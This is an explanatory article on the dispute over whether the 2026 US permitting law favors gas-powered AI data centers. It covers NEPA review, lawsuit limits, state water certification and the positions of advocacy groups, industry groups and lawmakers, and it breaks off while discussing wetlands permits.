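# The charge that the 2026 US permitting bill favors gas-powered AI data centers

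## The permitting bill and how federal permits work

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA, or "the bill") is a United States law that changes how federal agencies review and approve pipelines, power lines and other large projects. President Donald Trump signed it on December 3, 2026. Much of the argument over it concerned AI data centers, which use a lot of electricity and whose developers often plan to get it from natural gas. Critics called the bill a giveaway to that industry. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to House leaders about the text the Senate had passed, a group of legal scholars wrote that its "principal beneficiaries" were AI data centers and fossil fuel industries. But Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who helped write the bill, said it would "flood the grid with clean, affordable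 energy" and make data centers pay their fair share, in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The bill divided groups that are often allies, with unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026).

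Part of the disagreement depends on how many of the approvals that a gas-powered data center needs come from the federal government.

### What a federal permit is

Permitting means the government reviews and approvals a project needs before construction can begin. Most construction in the United States needs no federal approval. Federal agencies get involved when a project uses federal land or money, or when it includes an activity that federal law forbids without permission, such as filling a protected wetland.

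The approval need not be called a permit. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the revised text the bill's sponsors released in November, defines "authorization" to include leases, rights-of-way, easements and licenses, along with most other administrative decisions a federal agency must make before a project can go ahead. One project may need several of these from different agencies, which apply different tests and are not bound by each other's approvals.

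### What NEPA requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The duty falls on the agency and not on the company, and it arises only when the agency is about to take a "major federal action." Granting a permit can be one. How much study the agency owes depends on how serious the effects are likely to be:

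- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The agency checks that the project fits the category and moves on.
- An environmental assessment is a shorter study to find out whether the effects would be significant. If the agency concludes that they would not, it publishes that finding and the review ends.
- An environmental impact statement is the longest and most detailed kind of review. The agency compares alternatives, publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version before it decides.

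NEPA does not require an agency to reach any particular decision. An agency can find that a project will do serious damage and still approve it, as long as it has properly examined the effects first. The Supreme Court held this in 1989, and the November text writes it into the statute. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson 2026), an account of the bill after its Senate passage, points out that excusing a project from NEPA review does not approve it. The developer still needs whatever permit triggered the review.

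The law had moved in developers' favor before the bill. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much a NEPA review should cover. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one it is reviewing. By that reasoning, an agency reviewing a gas pipeline can probably leave out the emissions of a power plant the pipeline supplies.

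### Who can sue, and what a court can do

NEPA contained no right to sue, so opponents of an approval have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies' decisions. Bookbinder's critical legal memo on the September text, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), describes how these suits worked. Anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by the decision could sue in federal district court within six years. In practice, the plaintiff had to show a concrete injury. A family living beside the site would usually qualify, as would a Tribe that fishes an affected river or an environmental group with members nearby, but someone in another state who merely disapproved of the project would not.

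The September text cut the deadline to sue from six years to 150 days and moved the cases to the federal courts of appeals. Bookbinder, who objects to most of the bill, is not very troubled by the shorter deadline because people who took part in the review know by then whether they want to sue, and starting a case in an appeals court takes only a one-page petition. The November text also ties the right to sue to participation in the public comment period, according to a summary by the Democratic minority on the Senate's energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees.

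The six-year window to sue never applied to interstate gas pipelines. Under the Natural Gas Act, opponents must first ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves those pipelines, to reconsider. They have 30 days to do so, and then 60 days from FERC's answer to go to an appeals court. A 150-day limit on NEPA suits therefore matters much less for an interstate pipeline than for a wetlands permit, for example.

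A judge who finds a review faulty cannot order the agency to refuse the project. The judge usually sends the decision back for more work, and can either leave the approval standing in the meantime or cancel it. The judge can also order construction to stop, but only after weighing the harm on each side. In 2020, for example, a federal judge ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have prepared an environmental impact statement for the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The judge canceled the pipeline's easement under a Missouri River reservoir and ordered the operator to empty the line. The following year, an appeals court upheld the cancellation of the easement but overturned the shutdown order, and the pipeline kept operating.

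An agency that loses in court can fix its study and approve the same project again. Opponents mostly gain time, although a long enough delay can end a project whose financing depends on a start date. This is why both sides cared so much about remedies. The legal scholars wrote that, under the text the Senate passed, communities could no longer get a court to pause a project over a NEPA violation.

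### A data center with its own gas plant

Suppose a company buys several hundred acres of private farmland and plans a data center there, with about a gigawatt (GW) of gas turbines next to it. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large power plant. Electricity that a customer generates at its own site is known as behind-the-meter power. Nobody needs a federal license to build a gas-fired plant as such, whereas nuclear reactors and most private hydropower dams do need one. The main approvals are these:

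| Part of the project | Approval | Who usually decides | Does NEPA apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on private land | Zoning and building permits | County or city | No |
| Exhaust from the turbines | Air permit under the Clean Air Act | State or local air agency | No |
| A new interstate gas pipeline | Certificate under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act | FERC | Yes |
| Filling federally protected wetlands | Permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act | Army Corps of Engineers | Yes |
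| Effects of the pipeline or the fill on state waters | Certification under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act | State or Tribe | No |

The Clean Air Act is a federal law, but states issue most air permits under plans that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. A new plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons for some types of plant, generally needs a permit before construction starts, and a gigawatt of turbines can easily emit that much. The EPA issues these permits itself in a few places, including most Tribal land. Even those permits don't require NEPA review, because Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA in 1974. Air permits are therefore outside the statute that the bill's first title addresses.

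Federal power is strongest over the gas supply. FERC must find that a new interstate pipeline serves the "public convenience and necessity," and its certificate lets the pipeline company take land along the route by eminent domain. Where an interstate pipeline already runs close by, the company can often build a short connection to a data center under a blanket certificate, a standing approval from FERC for smaller jobs. State regulators generally oversee pipelines that begin and end inside one state, which matters a good deal in a gas-producing state like Texas.

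Whether a project needs a wetlands permit depends on the site. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Sackett v. EPA*, the Clean Water Act protects only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a river, lake or similar body of water. For small amounts of fill, typically up to half an acre at a commercial site, the Corps has nationwide permits, which it writes in advance for a whole class of projects. The Corps does its NEPA work when it writes them, so the individual developer faces little or none. Michigan and New Jersey run the section 404 program themselves.

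Section 401 lets states and Tribes refuse or set conditions on federally permitted projects that affect their waters. New York used this power in 2016 to block the Constitution gas pipeline, which FERC had already approved. The EPA has separately narrowed the power. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that the day before the bill was signed, the agency released a rule sharply limiting states' oversight of pipelines and other energy projects. Another bill would fold states' Section 401 decisions on gas pipelines into FERC's own NEPA review, according to the *American Energy and Mineral Infrastructure Act of 2026 Section-by-Section* (Senator Armstrong's office, 2026).

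A federal permit also brings other duties with it. Before granting one, an agency may have to consult wildlife officials under the Endangered Species Act and consider historic sites under the National Historic Preservation Act. Those duties bind federal agencies, so a project that needs no federal decision does not set them off. (The Endangered Species Act's ban on killing protected animals applies to everybody.)

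If the hypothetical data center were built on dry ground beside an existing pipeline, it might need no federal permit. NEPA would then not apply, and the bill's deadlines and limits on lawsuits would not speed up the project. The bill can make a large difference to a data center built on wet ground, a hundred miles and a state border from the nearest adequate gas supply, because that project could not go ahead without two federal approvals.

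### The authors and the structure of the bill

The chairs and senior Democrats of two Senate committees negotiated the bill. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, chairs Environment and Public Works, where Whitehouse is the senior Democrat. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, chairs Energy and Natural Resources, where Martin Heinrich of New Mexico is the senior Democrat.

Democrats particularly objected to the Trump administration's blocking of offshore wind projects. According to ABC News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (2026), the administration suspended five of them in December 2025, citing unspecified national security concerns, and they moved forward only after federal judges intervened. Whitehouse was still asking in September how the bill would stop the administration from blocking wind and solar. The sponsors responded with "permit certainty"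 provisions, which limit the government's power to delay, withhold or revoke a project's approval and protect gas pipelines as well as wind farms.

The September text ran to 417 pages, by the count in News From The States' *Bipartisan permitting bill in Congress could speed energy projects* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a section-by-section summary of that version, divides it into seven titles, four from the environment committee and three from the energy committee:

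- The NEPA title narrows the set of decisions that need a review, sets deadlines for the reviews that remain and restricts lawsuits over them.
- The Clean Water Act title changes state certification under Section 401 and the permits for filling wetlands.
- The Endangered Species Act title puts a timeline on consultations about protected wildlife and lets states take over some of that work.
- "Project Certainty" restricts the government's power to revoke or alter permits it has already granted.
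- The electric transmission title deals with high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and it includes the rules meant to make data centers pay for the grid costs they cause.
- The energy permitting title covers geothermal, hydropower, offshore energy and projects on federal land.
- The historic preservation title revises the review that agencies carry out for historic sites.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the bill, sorts the same text into twelve topics in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) and gives data centers' effect on electricity bills its own heading.

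The text kept changing, so an analysis from October may describe wording that never became law. The November version added titles on nuclear licensing and on various other matters, including wildfire smoke and the cleanup of polluted land. The sponsors attached it to H.R. 2347, an unrelated House bill on the taxation of damages for sexual abuse, so the law goes by two bill numbers (the original was S. 5653). By late November the bill was 614 pages long by the legal scholars' count. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law organization that opposed the bill, complained in its analysis of the November version that Congress had held no hearing and produced no committee report that might clear up the ambiguities.

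### Earlier attempts

Joe Manchin, then a Democratic senator from West Virginia, secured a promise of permitting legislation in 2022 in return for his vote on the Inflation Reduction Act, the Biden administration's main climate law. He withdrew his proposal from a government funding bill that September because it lacked the votes, and in December the Senate declined to add it to the annual defense bill. Congress passed some of what he wanted in June 2023 as part of a deal to suspend the federal debt limit. That law gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an environmental impact statement, and limited the number of pages in each. It also ordered approval of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas line that starts in West Virginia.

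Manchin tried again in 2024 with John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican. Their bill paired new transmission rules with faster oil and gas leasing, much the same trade that the four senators struck two years later. It too set a 150-day limit for filing lawsuits. The energy committee approved the bill in July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

In December 2025 the House passed its own bill, the SPEED Act (*Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act*), which covers NEPA but not transmission. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praised the bill's shorter filing windows, tighter rules on who may sue and limited remedies in *SPEED Act* (2025). Representative Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, objected in the floor debate (archived on govinfo) that it "blindfolds the agencies" by keeping them from considering new science. *Bipartisan American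 Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary from the conservative clean energy group ClearPath Action, describes the Senate bill as building on the SPEED Act and on the PERMIT Act, which the House had passed to change the Clean Water Act.

### Dates and current status

The four senators released the bill on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it on November 19 and the House on December 1 (Speaker Johnson's office, *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation*, 2026). Trump signed it into law two days later at the Interior Department's headquarters. Agencies still have to put it into practice. The September text gave them 180 days from enactment to revise their NEPA procedures. If the final version kept that period, the deadline is June 1, 2027.

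## The accusation and the organizations on each side

TIME published the best-known version of the charge on November 10, 2026, nine days before the Senate passed the bill. The headline of Chow (2026), *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’*, attributed the phrase to "critics," and the summary said environmentalists argue that the bill will make gas-powered data centers easier to build. TIME did not identify who said "massive giveaway" in either line. On December 1, *The Senate's Permitting Bill Is a Handout to Data Centers* (Grimes and Lemon, 2026) used the phrase as its own description. An October opinion piece in Common Dreams, *‘Permitting Reform’ Is a Giveaway to Data Centers and Fossil Fuels* (2026), had already argued that only Big Tech and Big Oil would gain.

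Opponents made the charge with different degrees of confidence. The Sierra Club's Florida chapter wrote in *BAAJA Legislation Could Accelerate a Data Center Boom* that the bill "could" speed up the industry. Friends of the Earth's *Resources Opposing Senate Permitting Reform Bill BAAJA* (2026) called the new fossil fuel infrastructure "likely to support" a wave of gas plants for data centers. Earthjustice stated the charge without a hedge in the title of *This bill will fast-track the dirty data center buildout* (2026). Representative Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, went further and said the bill was really "about" data centers and the energy infrastructure that powers them. The bill might help some gas-powered data centers without causing a boom or being mainly for data centers.

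Some critics were closer to the political center. An essay in Common Dreams quotes Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who once sat on an oil company's board, as saying the bill is designed to "lock in and subsidize natural gas" and other fossil projects at the expense of renewables. Her complaint is about how the bill treats gas compared with wind and solar, so it would apply even if no more data centers were built. John Podesta, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden on climate, urged the drafters to amend key provisions.

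### The letter from 185 groups

The most detailed statement of the charge is *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), a letter that 185 organizations sent to Congress on October 13 about the September text of the bill. They addressed it first to the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer in the Senate and Hakeem Jeffries in the House. The bill could not get past a Senate filibuster without Democratic votes.

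The letter lists twelve original signatories, including Food & Water Watch, the Center for Biological Diversity, Oil Change International, the Indigenous Environmental Network, the AI Now Institute and Third Act, which the writer Bill McKibben co-founded. Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, the Consumer Federation of America and the union National Nurses United also signed. Earthjustice, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the League of Conservation Voters also opposed the bill but are not among the letter's national signatories.

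The letter contains five separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The groups write that the bill "will spur a mass buildout of AI data centers." They reason that faster pipeline permits, grid connections and grid planning would remove obstacles to construction. The accuracy of this forecast depends on how many data centers are waiting for something the bill would speed up.

The groups also expect more gas, which they call the industry's "fuel of choice" because gas plants go up quickly and utilities have a financial incentive to build them. They cite the growth in gas capacity under development for data centers, from about 4 GW in early 2024 to more than 189 GW. All of that growth happened under the old permitting rules, so it shows that developers want gas and that those rules did not stop them from planning it, but it can't show how much the bill would add. The groups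 also make the much stronger claim that permitting reform "will not accelerate clean energy development," but even Earthjustice, which is on the same side, endorsed the bill's transmission policies.

The groups' complaint about rights to object is based on the bill's text. They cite shorter deadlines for lawsuits, limits on court orders that halt construction, and weaker state and Tribal authority under Section 401. Their conclusion that stopping a data center would become "virtually impossible" goes further than these provisions support, because most data centers still need zoning approval from a county or city, which can refuse it.

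They argue that the "project certainty" provisions could create lasting dependence by keeping a gas plant running even if its data center is never built or no longer needs the power. The plant's owner could sell the surplus to the grid. They add that a future president could not block permits for whole classes of energy projects. Supporters of wind power wanted that restriction because it would also apply to a president who dislikes wind.

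The last claim is about household bills. The groups concede that the bill "puts some guardrails" on shifting the cost of transmission projects to other customers, but they object that it leaves the public with other costs that data centers impose, for example on water systems and the wider electricity system. They also fault it for doing nothing about air pollution from on-site generators, a problem the bill did not create.

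The groups used stronger language in public. In the Center for Biological Diversity's press release *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), the center's Camden Weber called the bill "a golden ticket for huge AI data centers and tech billionaires." McKibben said it would be "highly ironic" for Congress to make data centers easier to build right after an election largely defined by opposition to them.

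### The Protect American AI Act

Many of these organizations had already fought an earlier bill in the same Congress. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from eastern Washington, brought the Protect American AI Act to the House Judiciary Committee, which scheduled it for a markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) two days later. The main account of what followed is *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* by Earthjustice, which was on the winning side.

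By that account, a data center or anything else that met a loose definition of "covered infrastructure" could have gone ahead without a proper environmental review. Opponents would have had 90 days to challenge its permits and fewer courts in which to do so. The bill also removed remedies, so a judge who found a review unlawful might have been unable to do anything about the permit. Within 24 hours, more than 130 organizations signed a letter against the bill. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said he would vote no "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law." The committee pulled the bill a few hours after the letter arrived.

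Like Baumgartner's bill, BAAJA sets short deadlines for lawsuits, restricts which courts can hear them and limits what a judge can order. But Baumgartner's bill gave these protections to data centers and related infrastructure, while BAAJA changes the rules for a wide range of projects, including wind farms and public transit. BAAJA's deadline is also longer, at 150 days in the September text, and it includes transmission policy and charges on data centers, which the earlier bill lacked. Massie's objection to special treatment therefore has much less force against BAAJA, and opponents had to argue that a general law would mostly help one industry.

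### The leaked call

Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers in their messaging, according to a leaked call transcript that Punchbowl News obtained. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), by the climate and energy news outlet Heatmap, describes the transcript and cites this planning as one reason the argument became so prominent.

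They could expect the message to work. Six days before the release, *Gas, solar, and tech companies all want this bill* (Corona, 2026) quoted the pollster Alex Lundry, who called data centers a "toxic" subject with voters. If you describe permitting reform as serving data centers, Lundry said, "the polling results get way worse."

The call shows that opponents had picked a line of attack when few people could have read the whole text. It is poor evidence that they were insincere, because many of them had been fighting data centers for months. In April, 120 organizations used *Protect Communities from Data Center Fast-Tracking in Permitting and Other Legislation* to ask congressional leaders to keep data center fast-tracking out of any legislation, and they listed permitting reform first among the bills that worried them. In June, more than 200 groups opposed a package of House data center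 bills, according to Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress*. Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026) reported that the League of Conservation Voters and the Sierra Club were preparing $250,000 of advertising against fossil-fueled data centers in the week after BAAJA's release.

The call also doesn't show whether the charge is true, since people often choose an accurate argument because it is popular. Supporters also chose their words, putting "Affordability and Jobs" in the title of a bill that rewrites environmental review.

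Opponents had warned in their campaign that the bill could help Trump build data centers and immigration detention centers. In a Heatmap commentary published the day Trump signed the bill, a writer who favored it noted that most of those effects would come from its changes to NEPA, and complained that many critics were vague about what NEPA reform they would accept. On this reading, the central dispute was over environmental review in general, and data centers were the example most likely to anger voters.

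### The case for the bill

Like the 185 groups, the climate advocacy group Evergreen Action stressed that gas is meeting most of the new demand from data centers. But it drew the opposite conclusion from this fact in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), published five days after the Senate vote.

The argument is that the old rules already favored gas. An interstate gas pipeline needs its main approval only from FERC, and its environmental review is fairly streamlined. A long transmission line needs approval from every state it crosses, and its federal review takes much longer. Wind and solar projects therefore wait for a connection, and data center developers who cannot wait build gas plants on site. If the bill speeds up power lines more than pipelines, it should make grid power more attractive relative to on-site gas.

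This is a serious answer to the charge, but developers are ordering turbines now. New lines will reduce that demand only if builders finish them soon enough and mostly clean power connects to them.

Evergreen Action also argued that the bill makes data centers pay their full share of grid costs "and then some," with the extra money lowering other customers' bills. It said the bill protects households if a data center closes early or never opens, and gives local governments technical help in judging proposals. The group called the bill a "hard fought compromise."

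The Democratic negotiators concentrated on costs. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Martin Heinrich as saying the bill would "make data centers pay their fair share of electricity and grid costs." In ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026), Sheldon Whitehouse said data centers were passing the cost of grid upgrades on to consumers and called the bill "a strong, bipartisan whack against an industry run amok." Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, made much the same point, saying that anyone who develops a data center now has to supply its power and put up the capital so that the surrounding community doesn't see higher prices.

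Whitehouse wanted the law to lead to more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support. Portuondo expects Whitehouse and the administration to fight over where the new investment goes.

Clean energy companies had a more practical interest. Heather O'Neill, who runs the trade group Advanced Energy United, told ABC News that slow and uncertain regulation had kept clean projects from getting power onto the grid. Wind developers in particular stood to gain from the permit certainty provisions, which gave pipelines the same protection.

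Oil and gas companies wanted that protection and faster pipeline approvals. In September 2025, a year before the bill appeared, several of their trade associations signed a joint letter asking Congress to pass permitting reform. The signers argued that faster permits would lower project costs and electricity prices and let energy developers deliver power "when and where it's needed." Opponents treated the industry's support as evidence against the bill. On the site *No Dirty Data Center Deal*, campaigners said the American Petroleum Institute backed the bill because it would speed up fossil-fueled data centers. But oil and gas companies have many other customers, and a general law on pipelines would interest them in any case.

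Some supporters also overstated their case. Heatmap found that a few had claimed the bill would not help data centers at all, and called that untrue. It also rejected the idea that the bill was "an unqualified gift" to the industry. The business press was less cautious. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reported the vote as a boost for data centers, renewable energy and fossil fuels.

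### The data center industry's position

The industry had wanted permitting reform for some time. The Data Center Coalition, its main trade group, also signed the September 2025 letter, which said faster permitting would let American companies "build the data centers needed to lead in artificial intelligence."

In *Permitting the AI Bubble* (2026), Brad Johnson compared the letter with the September text of the bill. Johnson, a fierce critic of the bill, runs Hill Heat, the climate politics newsletter behind the *No Dirty Data Center Deal* site. He found that the letter made three main requests: the SPEED Act's changes to environmental review, limits on state water quality certification, and faster approval of transmission lines, with the customers who benefit paying for them. In his view, the bill met all three. Most of the signers had endorsed the bill by mid-October, and none had publicly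 opposed it.

The industry got much of what it had asked for, but so did the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Council on Renewable Energy, which had signed the same letter. The comparison therefore does not show that the industry was the main beneficiary.

Cy McNeill, a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, told reporters in E&E News' *Can Big Tech save the permitting talks?* that permitting was not "a new policy priority for us." He called it "a pretty simple equation" and compared construction times for data centers with those for new energy infrastructure. In the same article, Senator Whitehouse wanted the industry to lobby for a deal, chiefly to counter Trump's hostility to wind power. He said it could make a big difference if AI and data companies told the White House "we need these damn electrons." He later described data centers as an industry run amok.

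The industry was more guarded about cost. In a July statement on a White House pledge to protect ratepayers, the Data Center Coalition (2026) said its members were committed to "paying our full energy costs." A month earlier, House members had proposed a separate bill on who should pay. Microsoft endorsed it, but the coalition said only that it was reviewing the details, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. None of these statements is about BAAJA itself. Together, they suggest that the industry wanted faster permits and publicly accepted paying its own energy costs, but was slower to endorse a law that would require it to.

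The argument over payment has continued since the bill passed. On December 3, the day Trump signed it, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt some data centers from the new charges. Food & Water Watch is organizing against the follow-up bill ahead of a House vote that could come on December 8, according to Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*.

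### Why climate groups split

| Organization | Position on the bill | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food & Water Watch, Center for Biological Diversity, Friends of the Earth | Against | More gas and data centers, weaker environmental laws |
| Earthjustice | Against, though it endorsed the transmission policies | Harm to clean water, Tribal rights, public lands and endangered species |
| Sierra Club, NRDC, League of Conservation Voters | Against | Weaker environmental safeguards |
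| Evergreen Action | For | More transmission, and data centers pay grid costs |
| Advanced Energy United and other clean energy trade groups | For | Regulatory certainty and faster grid connections |
| American Petroleum Institute and other oil and gas trade groups | For | Faster and more secure permits |
| Labor unions | Mostly for; National Nurses United against | Construction work, for the unions in favor |
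| Data Center Coalition | Sought permitting reform before the bill | Power supply that keeps pace with construction |
| White House | For | New energy investment, which it puts at $1.5 trillion |

The opponents were prominent, but they didn't speak for every environmental group. *Most environmental groups don't oppose the federal permitting bill* (Gilbert, 2026) tracked the positions of 100 of the largest American groups until November 4 and found that most did not oppose it. Groups that took no position also count as not opposing the bill, so this finding doesn't show that most supported it.

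Bittle and Corona (2026), in *The bipartisan energy bill tearing the climate movement apart*, describe the disagreement as a choice between building renewables and blocking fossil fuels. Lawsuits and long reviews can block fossil fuel projects. They are among the few tools a local group can use against a pipeline, and environmental organizations have spent fifty years learning to use them. They can also delay a wind farm or a power line. People who think the clean projects the country needs are already waiting in a queue will want to weaken these tools, while those who see a new generation of gas plants as the greater danger will want to keep them.

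In 2023, the researcher Joshua Lappen had warned that permitting reform could split the environmental movement, the clean energy industry and a faction he called "green growthers," who want to build clean infrastructure quickly and would side with the industry. According to Heatmap's signing-day commentary, which recalls the warning, the fight only partly followed that pattern. It did divide some newer groups that work only on climate, such as Evergreen Action, from older ones with broader aims, such as Earthjustice. Giving up some protection for wetlands or wildlife to build the grid faster can seem reasonable to a group that considers carbon dioxide far more important than other environmental harms, but much less so to one whose purpose is to protect endangered species.

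The "permit certainty" provisions were another sticking point. In October, *Why green groups won't endorse the Senate permitting deal* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that green groups thought the transmission changes were a clear gain but worried that these provisions would favor fossil fuels. A rule that makes permits hard to revoke protects whatever the administration in office approves, and *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reported that opponents feared the provisions would lock in Trump's decisions on federal land.

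The groups also disagreed about whether to wait for a better bill. *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (DiGangi, 2026) reported after the Senate vote that some Democrats thought they could get no better deal under a Republican president, while others refused to accept the changes to environmental law and to state and Tribal authority. The *No Dirty Data Center Deal* campaign asked members to vote no and negotiate a new bill in the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Trump would still have to sign that bill, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

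## What the bill does for gas plants and pipelines

Trump signed the Senate's version of H.R. 2347, but most published legal analysis covers earlier drafts. The Congressional Research Service summarized the September text. Earthjustice analyzed the substitute that the sponsors released in November, as did *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026). *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter that environmental law scholars sent to Senate Democrats on November 13, put the substitute at 494 pages. The version the Senate passed six days later had 614, so some provisions may have changed again before the vote.

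In these drafts, the bill does much more for gas pipelines than for gas plants. Pipelines would face less review, and states would lose most of their power to stop them. A gas plant would benefit mainly if its site needed a federal permit, such as one to fill a wetland. Some provisions that critics attacked would add little for pipelines, because Congress and the Supreme Court had already given the industry something similar.

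### Deadlines for environmental reviews

The bill's best-known deadlines have been law since 2023. The version that passed gives agencies one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The Federalist Society's *Major Changes to Federal Permitting and the National Environmental Policy Act* notes that the 2023 law also capped an impact statement at 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. Developers could already ask a court to order a late agency to comply within 90 days, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Revisiting Judicial Review*.

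The September text added penalties for agencies that miss a deadline. Bookbinder describes two of them, which he calls "somewhat bizarre." Senior career managers responsible for the review would have to spend at least half of each workweek fixing the delay. The agency's head could not travel more than 25 miles from their duty station on official business until the agency had published the review and issued all outstanding approvals. Only the secretary of defense was exempt. Bookbinder doubts that the Constitution allows all of this.

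The November text appears to add a one-year deadline for decisions that need neither an environmental assessment nor an impact statement, and developers could enforce it in court. Earthjustice points out that the bill never defines "project," so the deadline might cover broadcasting licenses and security clearances for defense facilities. For a data center, the deadline would most likely apply to a small wetlands permit or a right-of-way for a short pipeline across federal land.

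The bill also reduces the review work that agencies must finish by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service reports that under the September text, an agency could combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project. It could skip its own review if a state, a Tribe or another federal process had done an equivalent one. Other agencies would also have to accept the lead agency's decision about how much review a project needs. FERC is the lead agency for interstate gas pipelines, so the Army Corps of Engineers could no longer insist on a fuller study of a pipeline's river crossings.

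Another provision in the November text lets agencies disregard scientific or technical studies published after they announce a review. Bookbinder says agencies have normally had to consider everything the public submits before the comment deadline. Under the new provision, if FERC spent two years on an impact statement, it could ignore a study of pipeline leaks published in the first month, even if an objector submitted it before the deadline.

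A pipeline company would benefit from all of this, but how much depends on whether FERC would otherwise have been late. The deadlines don't speed up a state air permit, which is usually the main environmental approval for the turbines.

### Pipelines in existing rights-of-way

The scholars' letter lists "Exempting Gas Pipelines from Review" among the bill's twelve most harmful provisions. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), a paper on the September text from the free-market R Street Institute, which liked the idea, describes a milder provision that gives a categorical exclusion to upgrades of existing gas pipelines. It also mentions an exclusion for putting higher-capacity wires on existing power lines.

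An agency that uses a categorical exclusion is still following NEPA. It normally has to check for unusual circumstances, such as a rare species on the route, and opponents can sue if it ignores them. If Congress instead declares that approving a pipeline is not a "major federal action," NEPA doesn't apply to the approval, and opponents have no NEPA review to challenge.

The scholars cite section 3 of NEPA, where the bill puts the definitions, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that the September text added exclusions to the definition of "major federal action." This supports their reading. But the U.S. Senate substitute also has a section in the transmission title on "reconductoring and other activities in existing rights-of-way." R Street may have been describing that section, so both accounts could be right.

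Either version could help data centers a good deal. Gas companies often add capacity along an existing route by installing bigger compressors or laying a second pipe beside the first (called looping). When the nearest pipeline has no spare capacity, this kind of expansion is often the quickest way to get gas to a data center. The gas company would still need FERC's approval, which requires a finding that the public needs the project. But the environmental review, usually the slowest part of the process, could shrink to a checklist or disappear.

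Of all the bill's provisions on gas, this one gives the critics their best evidence. A pipeline that crosses new land would not qualify.

### State water certification and wetlands permits

Under the old version of Section 401, a state had up to a year to decide whether a project met the state's water quality standards. A company that sued over a refusal had to show that the state had made a mistake.

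Bookbinder explains that the November text reverses this burden. A state that refuses certification must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the project could not meet the standards even with changes or reasonable conditions. This is much harder than the usual test in civil cases, where a party only has to show that its version is more likely than not. The new burden applies only to refusals, so the state does not bear it when a neighbor sues over an approval.

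The bill treats pipelines even more favorably. According to Bookbinder, it exempts gas pipelines and transmission lines from Section 401, except for minor discharges from the compressor stations that push gas along a pipeline. New York blocked the Constitution pipeline in 2016 partly because construction would have disturbed about 250 streams, an objection states could no longer raise under this wording.

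The exemption also covers the power lines that wind and solar farms need, but states have used Section 401 to stop a variety of fossil fuel projects, as Bookbinder notes. Power lines have more often run into trouble with state siting boards and landowners, so the same exemption helps gas more. Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026), a guest post on the September text, objected that the bill "needlessly takes an ax" to an important protection for streams and rivers.

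Some of this would have happened without the bill, since the EPA's new rule also limits state oversight of pipelines. But a later EPA could repeal that rule without Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

A gas plant or data center that needs to fill wetlands doesn't get the pipeline exemption. The state can still refuse certification, although it would have to meet the new burden of proof if the developer sued.

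The bill also changes the wetlands permits. One of the Corps' nationwide permits, which the law calls general permits, covers oil and gas pipelines. Its half-acre limit applies to each crossing, so a long pipeline can use the permit dozens of times. In 2020, a federal judge in Montana suspended the pipeline permit across the country because the Corps had not properly considered endangered species. The Supreme Court soon restored it for every pipeline except Keystone XL.

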